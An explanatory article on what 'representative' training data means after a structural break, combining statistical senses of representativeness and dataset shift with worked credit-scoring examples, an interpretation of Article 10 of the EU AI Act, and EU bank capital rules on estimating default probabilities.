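# Representative training data after a structural break: what the law requires and what statistics can deliver

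## What "representative" means and how the world can change under the data

A predictive model uses records of earlier cases to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Several laws now require those records to be "representative". Under Recital 67 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), data sets should be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. European bank capital rules set a similar requirement for the loan histories that banks use to estimate risk. The word has no agreed technical definition. It is hardest to apply after a structural break, a lasting and usually abrupt change in the process that generates the data. When the COVID-19 pandemic hit in 2020, lenders had older records of conditions that had ended and few records of the new conditions.

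### Representative of what?

Developers usually divide their records into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of it, and hold back the test data until the end to estimate how large the errors will be in use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that, in statistical terms, all three parts belong to the sample, and the population is every case that could come up where the model will operate. For a loan model, this target population is mostly people who have not applied yet.

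Most developers split their data into training and test sets at random. A random split is a good check on overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, but it cannot show that the model suits its intended setting. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that such a test set is representative only of the original data set. A model can pass the test and still have learned a pattern that fails in use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that test data match the cases the model will face, because otherwise the scores will not indicate its real performance.

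Nobody can tell whether a data set is representative from the data alone, because the answer also depends on the population it is meant to represent. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) calls representativeness "a relational property". Ten thousand loans made in Vienna in 2019 may represent Viennese borrowers of that year very well and today's badly, even though the records are the same. The survey statistician Leslie Kish wanted researchers to define a population by its content, units, extent and time, a rule that *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* adopts. Of these four, time matters most after a structural break.

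A large sample can match the population less well than a small one. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that collected 250,000 responses a week about COVID-19 vaccination and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while an online panel of about 1,000 a week came close to the official figure. Collecting more data can even make the match worse. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) describes a 1998 Dutch survey in which a second month of fieldwork raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. The share of respondents with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, further below the 15.0% in the full sample.

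The Dutch statisticians could see this because official registers held the answer for everyone, including people who never responded. No such register exists for next year's borrowers. The *White Paper* states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. Taken literally, this means nobody can prove that the training data for a model of the future are representative. A modeller can still argue that the future will resemble some part of the past in the respects that matter.

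### Miniature, coverage, adequacy

The American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller tried to sort out the uses of "representative" in four papers on representative sampling in 1979 and 1980. They found so many that later readers disagree on the count. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six from the early papers, while Schouten and colleagues list nine. One use is mere praise for the data, with no reasoning behind it. Three others matter to anyone who has to meet a legal duty.

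A sample can be a *miniature* of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Anders Kiær, the first director of Norway's statistical office, built one in the 1890s. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes how he picked 13 of the country's 61 cities, sorted rural municipalities by main industry so that each industry had its correct weight, and had enumerators visit well-to-do and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones. Estimation from a miniature is trivial because the sample's average serves as the estimate for the whole country.

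No sample can be a miniature of the population in every respect. As Chasalow and Levy note, the proportions would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided Californians by sex, race and three age bands, which produced 54 groups. Adding ten occupations would make 540, many of them nearly empty. A sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another (*Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, 2020), so somebody has to choose the parameters.

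*Coverage* means that the data contain enough of every relevant kind of case, whatever the proportions. Machine-learning researchers seem to prefer this sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced data sets at NeurIPS 2021, a large conference in the field, and found that 66 relied on coverage and 15 on the miniature.

They also measured how the choice of sample affects a model's predictions. They drew samples of about 31,000 people from census records for California and trained models to predict income. A miniature sample gave a mean squared error of 0.7915 on Californians outside the training data, almost as good as the 0.7912 from a training set five times the size. A coverage sample, which favoured unusual people over common types, gave 0.8321. But it narrowed the gap between the model's predictions for White and for Native American residents, who make up 0.9%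 of the data, from 0.24 to 0.16 on the researchers' measure. Which sample is more representative therefore depends on what the model is for.

The third sense is *adequacy for a stated purpose*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes representativeness as a data set's ability to support an accurate model for a target population, without reference to proportions. A small, lopsided data set can be adequate for some purposes. For example, a few cases are enough to refute the belief that something never happens. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard draw this kind of example from Kruskal and Mosteller.

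Sikorski and colleagues work out what makes a sample adequate for carrying a causal finding over to a population. The same causal structure must hold in both, and the variables that could distort the effect in question must have the same distribution. Everything else may differ, so the sample can fall far short of a full miniature of the population. A lender who only wants forecasts needs even less, because a stable correlation is enough. But a structural break can end that stability, and careful sampling cannot restore it.

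### A random sample of the past

Random selection is the standard way to obtain a miniature of a population, but its guarantee covers only the list the sample is drawn from. If that list contains only past cases, the guarantee does not extend to later ones. Statisticians noticed this gap early. Bethlehem reports that Verrijn Stuart, of Statistics Netherlands, remarked in 1926 that statistical offices collect data at one moment and then publish them as figures for a whole period.

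Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the same premium as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers cited mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Their opponents replied that, after the Civil War, the past was no longer a guide to the future. The dispute was mainly about whether the figures could represent people living after slavery, and less about whether they had been accurate.

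The underlying mathematics is short. Call a period in which the process stays roughly the same a regime. Suppose that a share *w* of the records comes from an old regime with distribution *p*<sub>old</sub>, and the rest from a new one with distribution *p*<sub>new</sub>. A record drawn at random from the whole file then follows the mixture

*w* · *p*<sub>old</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *p*<sub>new</sub>.

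Drawing more records brings the sample closer to this mixture and no closer to *p*<sub>new</sub>. The mixture may not match the distribution in any actual month.

In Example A, a lender has 100 monthly loss rates. The first 80 vary around one level and the last 20 around a higher one, with independent monthly noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The break size is the change in level, measured in standard deviations, and we use 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In percentage terms, if the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points and the first level is 1%, a break size of 0.5 raises the level to 1.1%.

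On average, the mean of all 100 months lies a fifth of the way from the old level to the new one, so it falls short of the new level by 0.8 times the break size (0.2, 0.4 or 0.8). The smallest break is also hard to detect, because the difference between the mean of the first 80 months and the mean of the last 20 has a standard error of √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25, which is as large as the break itself.

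*Predictive Representativity* (2025) concludes that even perfect representativeness in one population "says nothing about performance" in another. That is right if nothing links the two populations, but usually part of the underlying process survives the change, and the usefulness of an old record depends on which part.

### How the process can change

Changes differ, first of all, in their course over time. A structural break is like a bridge that closes for good: the café beside it loses its commuters from one week to the next and does not get them back. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe a history with *m* breaks as *m* + 1 regimes in a regression,

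*y*<sub>t</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub>′β + *z*<sub>t</sub>′δ<sub>j</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>,

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the outcome at time *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> and *z*<sub>t</sub> are inputs, *u*<sub>t</sub> is noise and *j* numbers the regime. The coefficients β hold throughout, while δ<sub>j</sub> jumps at each break. This is a partial structural change, and records from every regime still help to estimate β. In a pure structural change every coefficient jumps.

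Gradual drift, such as shoppers paying in cash a little less often each year, has no such date. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), about a cancer registry in British Columbia, names clinical practice, reporting standards and patient demographics as sources of drift, and treats drift and representativeness as separate problems. Separating them is convenient for planning a project, but when the target population includes future patients, drift makes the training data unrepresentative.

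Some regimes recur. A seaside town alternates between a summer regime and a winter one, so last July's records become useful again when summer returns. Casini and Perron's framework also allows for this, since a model can have fewer distinct states than regimes.

The other difference is what changes. If *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the outcome, the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*), the mix of inputs times the chance of each outcome given the inputs. It also equals *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main types of shift according to which of these factors changes.

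In covariate shift, the mix of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, far more of a doctor's patients have flu in January than in June, but flu causes the same fever and cough in both months.

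In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes. For example, if an examination board raises the pass mark, a script that would have passed last year may now fail. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation.

Any of these shifts can come from biased selection of the records or from a changing environment, which *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) ranks as the two most important causes. Better sampling corrects only biased selection.

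Real cases can involve more than one kind of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example of concept shift, which seems right. Its example of covariate shift is a period of rising wages in which a rule based on income slowly fails. But if prices rise along with wages, a given income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so the example also involves concept shift.

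### Two changes in one loan book

Example B separates two kinds of change. A bank lends to employees and to the self-employed. Either the mix of borrowers changes, or the self-employed begin to default more often.

| | Self-employed share of loans | Default rate, employees | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Mix changes (covariate shift) | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
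| Self-employed default more (concept shift) | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |

Suppose the bank's model correctly estimates the original default rates of 2% and 6%. After the change of mix, its estimate for each borrower is still right, and the bank only has to recompute the overall default rate from the new shares. After the rise in defaults, the model underestimates the risk of every self-employed borrower by four percentage points, and the bank can't correct this from its old records. But the overall default rate rises more after the change of mix, so a bank that watched only that rate would worry more about the change that didn't make its estimates for borrowers wrong.

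Whether the old records are representative also depends on the sense of the word. Once the mix has changed, they are no longer a miniature of the book, but they still cover both groups and are enough to estimate each group's risk. If instead the self-employed start to default more often, the records still match the book's composition exactly and cover both groups, but they are inadequate for the purpose.

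The type of a change depends on the model's inputs as well as on what changed in the world. The analysis so far assumes that the bank records who is self-employed. If it does not, and nothing else in the file indicates it, the change in mix looks like concept shift, because applicants with the same files as before now default at 4.0% instead of 2.8%.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. A milder version of Example B shows how much can depend on the difference. Suppose the self-employed share of new loans rises from 20% to 25%, and no new loan is old enough to have defaulted. Under covariate shift, the overall default rate will be 3.0%. Under label shift, the self-employed still make up about 43% of defaulters and 19% of those who repay, so their share of new loans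 can reach 25% only if about 24% of all new borrowers are going to default. Any experienced lender would rightly dismiss the second figure, but only because of what lenders know about loans, since the application records are consistent with both.

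## What the EU AI Act asks of training data

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and Article 10 governs the data used to develop high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules but left the sentence on representative data unchanged. Its changes to Article 10 are mostly organizational. It moved a permission to process sensitive personal data in order to find bias from paragraph 5 to a new Article 4a, and added cross-references in paragraphs 1 and 6.

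### The clauses one by one

Article 10(2) lists practices that a provider must apply to its training, validation and testing data. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Points (d), (e) and (h) matter most after a structural break.

Point (d), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the provider to formulate its assumptions, in particular about the information that the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Every scorer built on past loans assumes that new applicants will repay about as often as earlier borrowers with the same file. Concept shift makes that assumption false. A provider that has written down the assumption and its reasons for believing it at least knows what to check when conditions change.

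Point (e) requires an assessment of the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the data sets. After a break, a lender has many old records of doubtful suitability and very few new ones. The Commission's 2021 proposal required a "prior assessment". The final text omits "prior", which makes it harder for a provider to argue that one check at the start of the project was enough.

Point (h) concerns gaps or shortcomings "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", and how the provider can address them. Suppose a bank records whether each borrower defaults within a year. Ten months after a break, it has no complete outcomes from the new regime, which is a gap it has to identify. The wording also implies that some gaps prevent compliance however well the provider has documented them.

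Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose. They must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people the system will assess. The Act does not specify which statistics to use or what thresholds to meet.

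The last sentence of Article 10(3) lets a provider meet these criteria with a single data set or a combination of data sets. This helps after a break, because a provider can add a small set of new records to a large set of old ones. But the combined data then come from two regimes, so the provider still has to decide how much weight to give each set.

Article 10(4) requires data sets to take into account what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, but does not list time. A provider could argue that the legislators chose to leave time out, so data from the right country and the right kind of borrower are enough, however old the data are.

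That argument is weak. The 2021 proposal named only the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. Legislators later added the word "contextual", which easily covers economic conditions. The Act also defines intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use". The people a scorer will assess are future applicants, so a provider can't judge whether its data represent them without considering time. Still, Article 10(4) doesn't mention the date of records, so a provider that uses it as a checklist will have to add that item.

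Under Article 10(6), a system built without training, such as a scorecard that experts wrote by hand, has to meet the data requirements only for its testing data. After a structural break, its provider still needs test cases that resemble future applicants.

### What "to the best extent possible" covers

The commas around "to the best extent possible" in Article 10(3) leave some doubt about whether the phrase softens the whole list, including "representative". If it does, a provider with only pre-break records could argue that it had used the best data in existence.

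The word order suggests that "to the best extent possible" does not qualify "representative", because the phrase comes after that word and after the "and". Recital 67, which explains the article, repeats the formula without the second comma, so that the phrase runs straight on into "free of errors and complete". The recital later refers to the requirement that data sets be "to the best extent possible complete and free of errors", without mentioning representativeness. Recitals do not bind by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one leaves little doubt that the phrase applies only to errors and completeness.

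The drafting history is also consistent with this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", with no qualifier. In its negotiating position of December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states, inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors" and left "representative" unchanged. The Parliament's position of June 2023 used "sufficiently representative". The final text includes both qualifiers, which came from different institutions and softened different requirements.

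The difference matters to a lender after a break, because only a duty to do one's best excuses a lender who could not have done better. However, "sufficiently" allows an imperfect match, and how imperfect it may be depends on the intended purpose. Of the three senses of "representative" set out earlier (miniature, coverage and adequacy for a stated purpose), this wording fits adequacy best. The sentence on statistical properties adds a requirement about groups of people, which is closer to coverage.

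The short summary on the Commission's page leaves out both qualifiers, so readers who rely on it may miss them. It describes the required data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", which is close to the abandoned proposal of 2021. The Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force.

### Who has to comply, and from when

A software company that sells a credit scorer is a provider, and so is a bank that builds one for its own use. A bank that buys a scorer is a deployer. Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 26(4) to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Under recital 58, models that calculate banks' capital requirements are not high-risk, and bank capital law has its own rules for their data. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is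 higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scorers from 2 August 2026, but the EU passed a regulation postponing them. The Parliament voted on it on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Secondary sources disagree about when it was adopted. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because the Parliament had not yet voted.

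Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the law on these products already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the application of Article 10 there. The amending regulation also moved machinery out of the group of products to which Article 10 applies directly.

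Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date may keep selling others of the same type and model under this exemption, as long as the design stays the same.

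Suppose a company sells its scorer to one private bank in November 2027 and a structural break follows in 2029. In 2030 the company can still sell the same scorer to other private banks without Article 10 ever having applied to its training data. A competitor that retrains its own scorer on post-break data may have to comply fully with Article 10, if retraining counts as a significant change in design. The grace period therefore gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when a break has made it unreliable.

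### The moment at which the data must be representative

Article 10 contains no date by which, or period for which, data must be representative. This matters in Example C, where a company trains a credit scorer on loans from 2023 to 2027. In March 2028 the default rate among the self-employed rises from 6% to 10%, as in the second case of Example B. The company sells its first copy in January 2029. Assume that an error of four percentage points for every self-employed applicant is too large for the data to count as sufficiently representative.

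Article 10(3) measures the data against the system's intended purpose, and a scorer that goes on sale in 2029 is meant to assess applicants from 2029 onwards. These data met the criteria in 2027, but that is enough only on the most lenient reading of Article 10(1), which considers only the time of development because high-risk systems "shall be developed on the basis of" data sets that meet the criteria. The Act's definition of testing data, which Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* sets beside the article, also refers to a later moment. Testing data serve to confirm the system's expected performance "before its placing on the market or putting into service", and a test set that ends in 2027 can't confirm how the scorer will perform in 2029.

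On the second reading, the data must be representative when the system enters the market. Besides the definition of testing data, supporters can cite the wording of other articles. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently "throughout" its lifecycle, while Article 10 has no such phrase. When the legislators wanted data to be representative during use, they gave the duty to the deployer and applied it to input data, in Article 26(4).

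On the third reading, the duty lasts as long as the system is in use. Article 8 provides that high-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements, without naming a date. Article 72 obliges providers to monitor their systems after sale so that they can evaluate "continuous compliance" with a group of requirements that includes Article 10. If compliance with Article 10 were fixed on the day of sale, providers would have no continuing compliance with it to evaluate. The counterargument is that the group also includes requirements on accuracy, human oversight and logging, so "continuous compliance" would still have meaning if it applied only to those.

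| Do the 2023–2027 data comply? | Duty applies at development | Duty applies at market entry | Duty applies throughout use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example C: break in March 2028, first sale in January 2029 | Yes | No | No |
| Variant: break in March 2030, first sale in January 2029 | Yes | Yes | Until the break |

In Example C, the choice between the market-entry and continuous readings makes no difference. It matters when the break follows the sale. On the continuous reading, the company in the variant is in breach from March 2030, although its data have not changed and nobody can yet see the higher default rate in completed outcomes. That is harsh for a clause about how providers build data sets. The market-entry reading avoids this result, and borrowers keep some protection because monitoring, corrective action and the accuracy requirement still apply after the sale. The text supports the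 market-entry reading better, though a cautious provider would plan for the stricter one.

On the market-entry reading, the relevant date may differ between copies of the same system, because EU product law normally treats each unit as a separate placing on the market. If that holds for software, a copy of the scorer that the company sells after the break of March 2030 needs data that are representative when it is sold, even though earlier copies were lawful. Under Recital 39, only the first unit counts, but the recital says this expressly for the purpose of the grace period in Article 111(2). It is unclear how the unit rule applies to a scorer that many banks use through one online service.

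### Result or procedure

Lawyers can also disagree about whether the provider must use data that are in fact sufficiently representative or must follow a sound procedure for choosing and checking them.

The plainest argument that Article 10(3) requires a result is its wording, which says that data sets "shall be" sufficiently representative. Article 10(2) already prescribes the procedure, so Article 10(3) would add very little if it were about procedure too. Further evidence is that the legislators used the phrase "to the best extent possible" to limit the duty to best efforts for errors and completeness, but not for representativeness. Article 11 also requires the technical documentation to demonstrate that the system complies, which goes further than recording the steps taken.

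The argument for reading the duty as procedural is that, as described earlier, nobody can prove that data represent future borrowers. If the Act strictly required that result, nobody could show that any forecasting model complies, which the legislators can hardly have intended when they put credit scoring on a list of permitted uses. The Act's softer wording fits this reading, since "sufficiently" and "appropriate" call for judgement and Article 10(4) requires only that data sets "take into account" their setting. Under Article 8, the generally acknowledged state of the art also counts in deciding whether a system complies.

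Suppose that before the sale in January 2029, the company in Example C finds signs of the break in early arrears, records that it has no complete outcomes from the new regime, raises its estimates for the self-employed and warns its customers. It has then done what the law requires on the procedural reading, but it may still be in breach on the result reading. Article 10(3) sets requirements only for the data sets, so correcting the model's output does not help, and the old loans still show self-employed borrowers defaulting at 6%.

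Now suppose another company sells a similar scorer at the same time without checking its data. In its market, only the mix of borrowers has changed. By luck, its old records still give the right default rate for each group, so they are adequate for scoring individual applicants. The company complies under the result reading but not under the procedural one.

Article 10(1) resolves at least the second case. It requires data sets to meet the criteria in paragraphs 2, 3 *and* 4, so luck is no defence. The careful company's position is less certain. On the most convincing reading, Article 10(3) does demand a result, but an authority should judge it by what the state of the art could establish at the time, and in view of the intended purpose. If the early arrears already showed that the old records were badly wrong about the self-employed, good paperwork would not make those records representative.

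The provider has some control over the intended purpose because it writes the instructions for use. In Example C, the default rate of employees stayed at 2%. If the company restricts the scorer to employees until it has new data on the self-employed, the same old records may well be sufficiently representative. This would shrink its market, and the restriction must apply in practice, not only in the instructions, because sales materials also help determine the intended purpose under the Act.

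### Guidance and the missing standard

The Act gives no figure for how representative "sufficiently representative" data must be, and the 2026 amendment added neither a figure nor a method for setting one. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to the Act are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, rather than that it is vague, but her description is accurate for Article 10(3) because the amendment changed the deadline and kept the wording.

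Some of the people who have to turn Article 10 into technical rules also find its language difficult. James Davenport of the University of Bath convenes the European working group drafting the standard on data. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) explained that his group was not standardising the old Article 10(5), on sensitive data, partly because it was a permission, not a requirement, and partly because there was a lack of prior work. He also asked how anyone would standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" is similarly hard to standardise, but the group can't leave it out because it is a requirement.

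Commission guidance may eventually help, because Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 10. The drafts it has released on high-risk systems deal with other matters and do not address the criticisms of Article 10. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that one appeared on 19 May 2026, after the Commission missed a February deadline. That draft helps readers decide whether a system is high-risk under Article 6, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) by the IDPC, the Maltese data protection regulator. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, describes another draft, on reporting serious incidents.

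A more detailed answer should come from prEN 18284, a draft standard on the quality and governance of data sets in AI that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* gives the published scope, under which the standard "defines metrics and methodology" for assessing characteristics "such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". It will cover training, validation and test data for any AI technology. So the drafters intend to make representativeness measurable, but the scope does not list the metrics or specify whether any of them compares older records with newer ones.

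Davenport's outline of the draft from June 2025 lists a chapter on maintaining data sets, including their retirement, and one on their use, which covers the independence of testing data. A rule on when to retire old data would be directly relevant to structural breaks. At the time, Davenport was still asking for more input, "especially on data set governance and life cycle".

Work on the draft began on 5 September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development. European Parliament Research reported in October that every standard in the Commission's request was still under development except one on quality management. CEN and CENELEC had by then missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

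To speed up standardisation, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets a standard skip the final formal vote after a positive public enquiry. The drafters then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If prEN 18284 takes this route, its lack of a rule on structural breaks may not be fixed until the second edition, even if someone points it out during the enquiry.

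On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standard will gain its main legal effect only when a reference to it is published in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the Commission first reviews the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference published. A system that complies with the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Providers may still show compliance in another way, but they then have to make the whole argument themselves.

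This presumption could decide a case like Example C. If the final standard requires providers to compare their data with the target population by age, sex and occupation, but contains no test for changes over time, the company's old records would pass. The self-employed still make up 20% of borrowers. The authority would have to prove that the relation between occupation and default had changed, which might take a year or more of new outcomes. It could also argue that the presumption does not apply, since Article 40 limits it to the requirements that a standard covers. In the meantime, a provider with a certificate of conformity could keep selling a scorer that underestimates the risk of every self-employed applicant.

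## What European bank capital rules ask of historical data

Banks that estimate the risk of their loans for capital purposes must meet a separate representativeness requirement, which is older than the AI Act and has far more detailed instructions. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, so that shareholders absorb unexpected losses before depositors do. The first international standard, Basel I of 1988, applied the same rules to every bank and did not allow internal models of credit risk. Basel II, in 2004, allowed banks to use their own estimates, and EU law lets them do so with their supervisor's permission. The most basic of these estimates is the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

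The lower the estimated probability of default (PD), the less capital a bank needs, so a bank saves money if it can present a run of good years as normal. In 2013, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, found that capital requirements also differed between banks for reasons unrelated to risk, such as definitions and modelling choices. Its main remedy for the models themselves was the *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). LGD stands for loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults.

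### The articles and their amendment

The guidelines explain three articles of the Capital Requirements Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 575/2013. Article 174(c) requires the data behind a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or exposures. Article 179(1)(d) requires the borrowers and lending standards in the data to be comparable with the bank's own, and the economic conditions to be relevant to current and foreseeable ones. Article 180 requires banks to estimate default probabilities "from long run averages of one-year default rates". UK law retained this wording in *Article 180 Requirements specific to PD estimation*.

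Under Article 180, a bank bases its capital calculation on the default rate of an average year, so that its capital is already in place when a bad year comes. A lender deciding on an application needs to know how likely default is in the near future. Old records that would mislead the lender about next year may therefore suit the capital calculation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), usually called CRR3, amended the Capital Requirements Regulation. The credit risk consultant Willem Pretorius reports in *Representativeness* (2025) that Article 180 now requires data to include "a representative mix of good and bad years" of the relevant economic cycle. The EBA's 2017 guidelines already contained the idea, but a national supervisor can decline to follow EBA guidelines if it gives reasons, an option it doesn't have with a regulation.

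Supervisors must also follow the European Commission (2022) regulation on how to assess internal models. The EBA's guidelines predate that regulation and cite article numbers from a 2016 draft, so those references need checking against the adopted text.

### Development and calibration

The guidelines require a bank to assess representativeness separately for development, in which it builds the model that ranks borrowers by risk, and for calibration, in which it sets the level of risk for each grade. The bank has to use statistical tests specified in its own policies, or qualitative methods where such tests are impossible.

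| | Development | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank compares with its current loans | Scope of the model, definition of default, risk characteristics, lending standards and recovery policies | The same, plus current and foreseeable economic or market conditions |
| Remedy for a mismatch | Use another sample or part of the data, or include the differing characteristic in the model | Keep all the data, adjust the estimate and add a margin of conservatism |

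When a bank develops a model, defaulters may make up a larger share of the sample than of the loan book, as long as the bank has enough defaulters and non-defaulters and documents the difference. The sample therefore doesn't have to be a miniature of the book, but it must reflect the range of risk characteristics among current borrowers, which is close to coverage. For calibration, the guidelines require adequacy for a stated purpose, because the sample's range must be comparable to that of current borrowers only "to the degree required" to avoid a biased estimate.

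The EBA left banks more freedom in developing their models because it wanted the models to stay sensitive to risk. It was stricter about calibration, which determines how much capital a bank must hold. When a bank calculates its yearly default rates, it may leave out only cases that it wrongly recorded as defaults and borrowers that it wrongly assigned to the model, so it can't drop a year for having unusual conditions.

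In Example B, the default rate of the self-employed rises from 6% to 10%. Suppose the bank has eight years of data from before the change and two from after it. It may develop its ranking model on the two recent years alone, if they contain enough defaults. But it has to start calibration from the average of all ten years, which is 6.8%. If the change is permanent, that average is 3.2 percentage points too low, and the bank has to correct it with an explicit adjustment.

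The guidelines allow the bank to calculate that adjustment by leaving out the old years, so it can end up at 10% either way. Keeping the old data lets the supervisor see both figures, 6.8% and 10%, and challenge the reasons for moving from one to the other.

### Good years and bad years

A bank's history of default rates must cover at least five years. Under the EBA guidelines, older years also count as relevant if the bank needs them to show how widely default rates are likely to vary. A bank whose last five years were all good must therefore include earlier ones. To judge whether the mix of years is representative, a bank must consider how much the default rates varied, whether economic indicators point to bad years, and whether the economic, legal or business environment changed significantly.

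If the mix is representative, the long-run average is simply the mean of the yearly default rates. If there are too few bad years, the bank has to adjust the mean. In Example D, a bank has eight good years with a default rate of 1% and two bad years with a rate of 4%. The mean is

(8 × 1% + 2 × 4%) / 10 = 1.6%.

Suppose that one year in three is typically bad for this kind of loan. The adjusted average is then

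2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 4% = 2.0%.

The bank has not observed the additional bad years, so it needs a basis for assuming their number and default rate. The usual method, according to Pretorius, is backcasting. The bank estimates how its default rates moved with an economic variable such as unemployment, then uses older figures for that variable to reconstruct default rates for years before its records begin. However long the series, this works only if the relation between unemployment and default was the same in those earlier years, with no structural break.

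For retail loans, the guidelines also let a bank give recent years more weight if they predict losses better. That would help after a break. But the guidelines predate CRR3, so a bank that wants to use this option should first check that the amended Article 180 still permits it.

Once it has a long-run average default rate, the bank applies its ranking model to a calibration sample and scales the results to match that average. The guidelines require a balance between making the sample resemble the current loan book and making it reflect the likely range of default rates. After a structural break these aims conflict, because recent borrowers resemble the current book best but have lived through only one kind of economy.

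### How many bad years are typical?

Neither the guidelines nor the amended article, as Pretorius describes it, gives a number for a "representative mix". In Example D, raising the assumed share of bad years by ten percentage points raises the average default rate by 0.3 points. A bank and its supervisor can therefore agree on every record in the file but arrive at different average default rates because they assume different shares of bad years.

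For Dutch residential mortgages, Pretorius lists five bad periods in about 25 to 30 years: 2002–2003, 2008–2009, 2012–2013, 2019–2020 and 2022–2023. (The fourth includes the start of the pandemic, on which the EBA issued separate principles in 2022.) He concludes that a bad year comes about once every five years. But each period touches two calendar years. If both count as bad, there were ten bad years, or at least one in three. With the default rates of Example D, one bad year in five gives an average default rate of about 1.6%, while at least one in three gives at least 2.0%.

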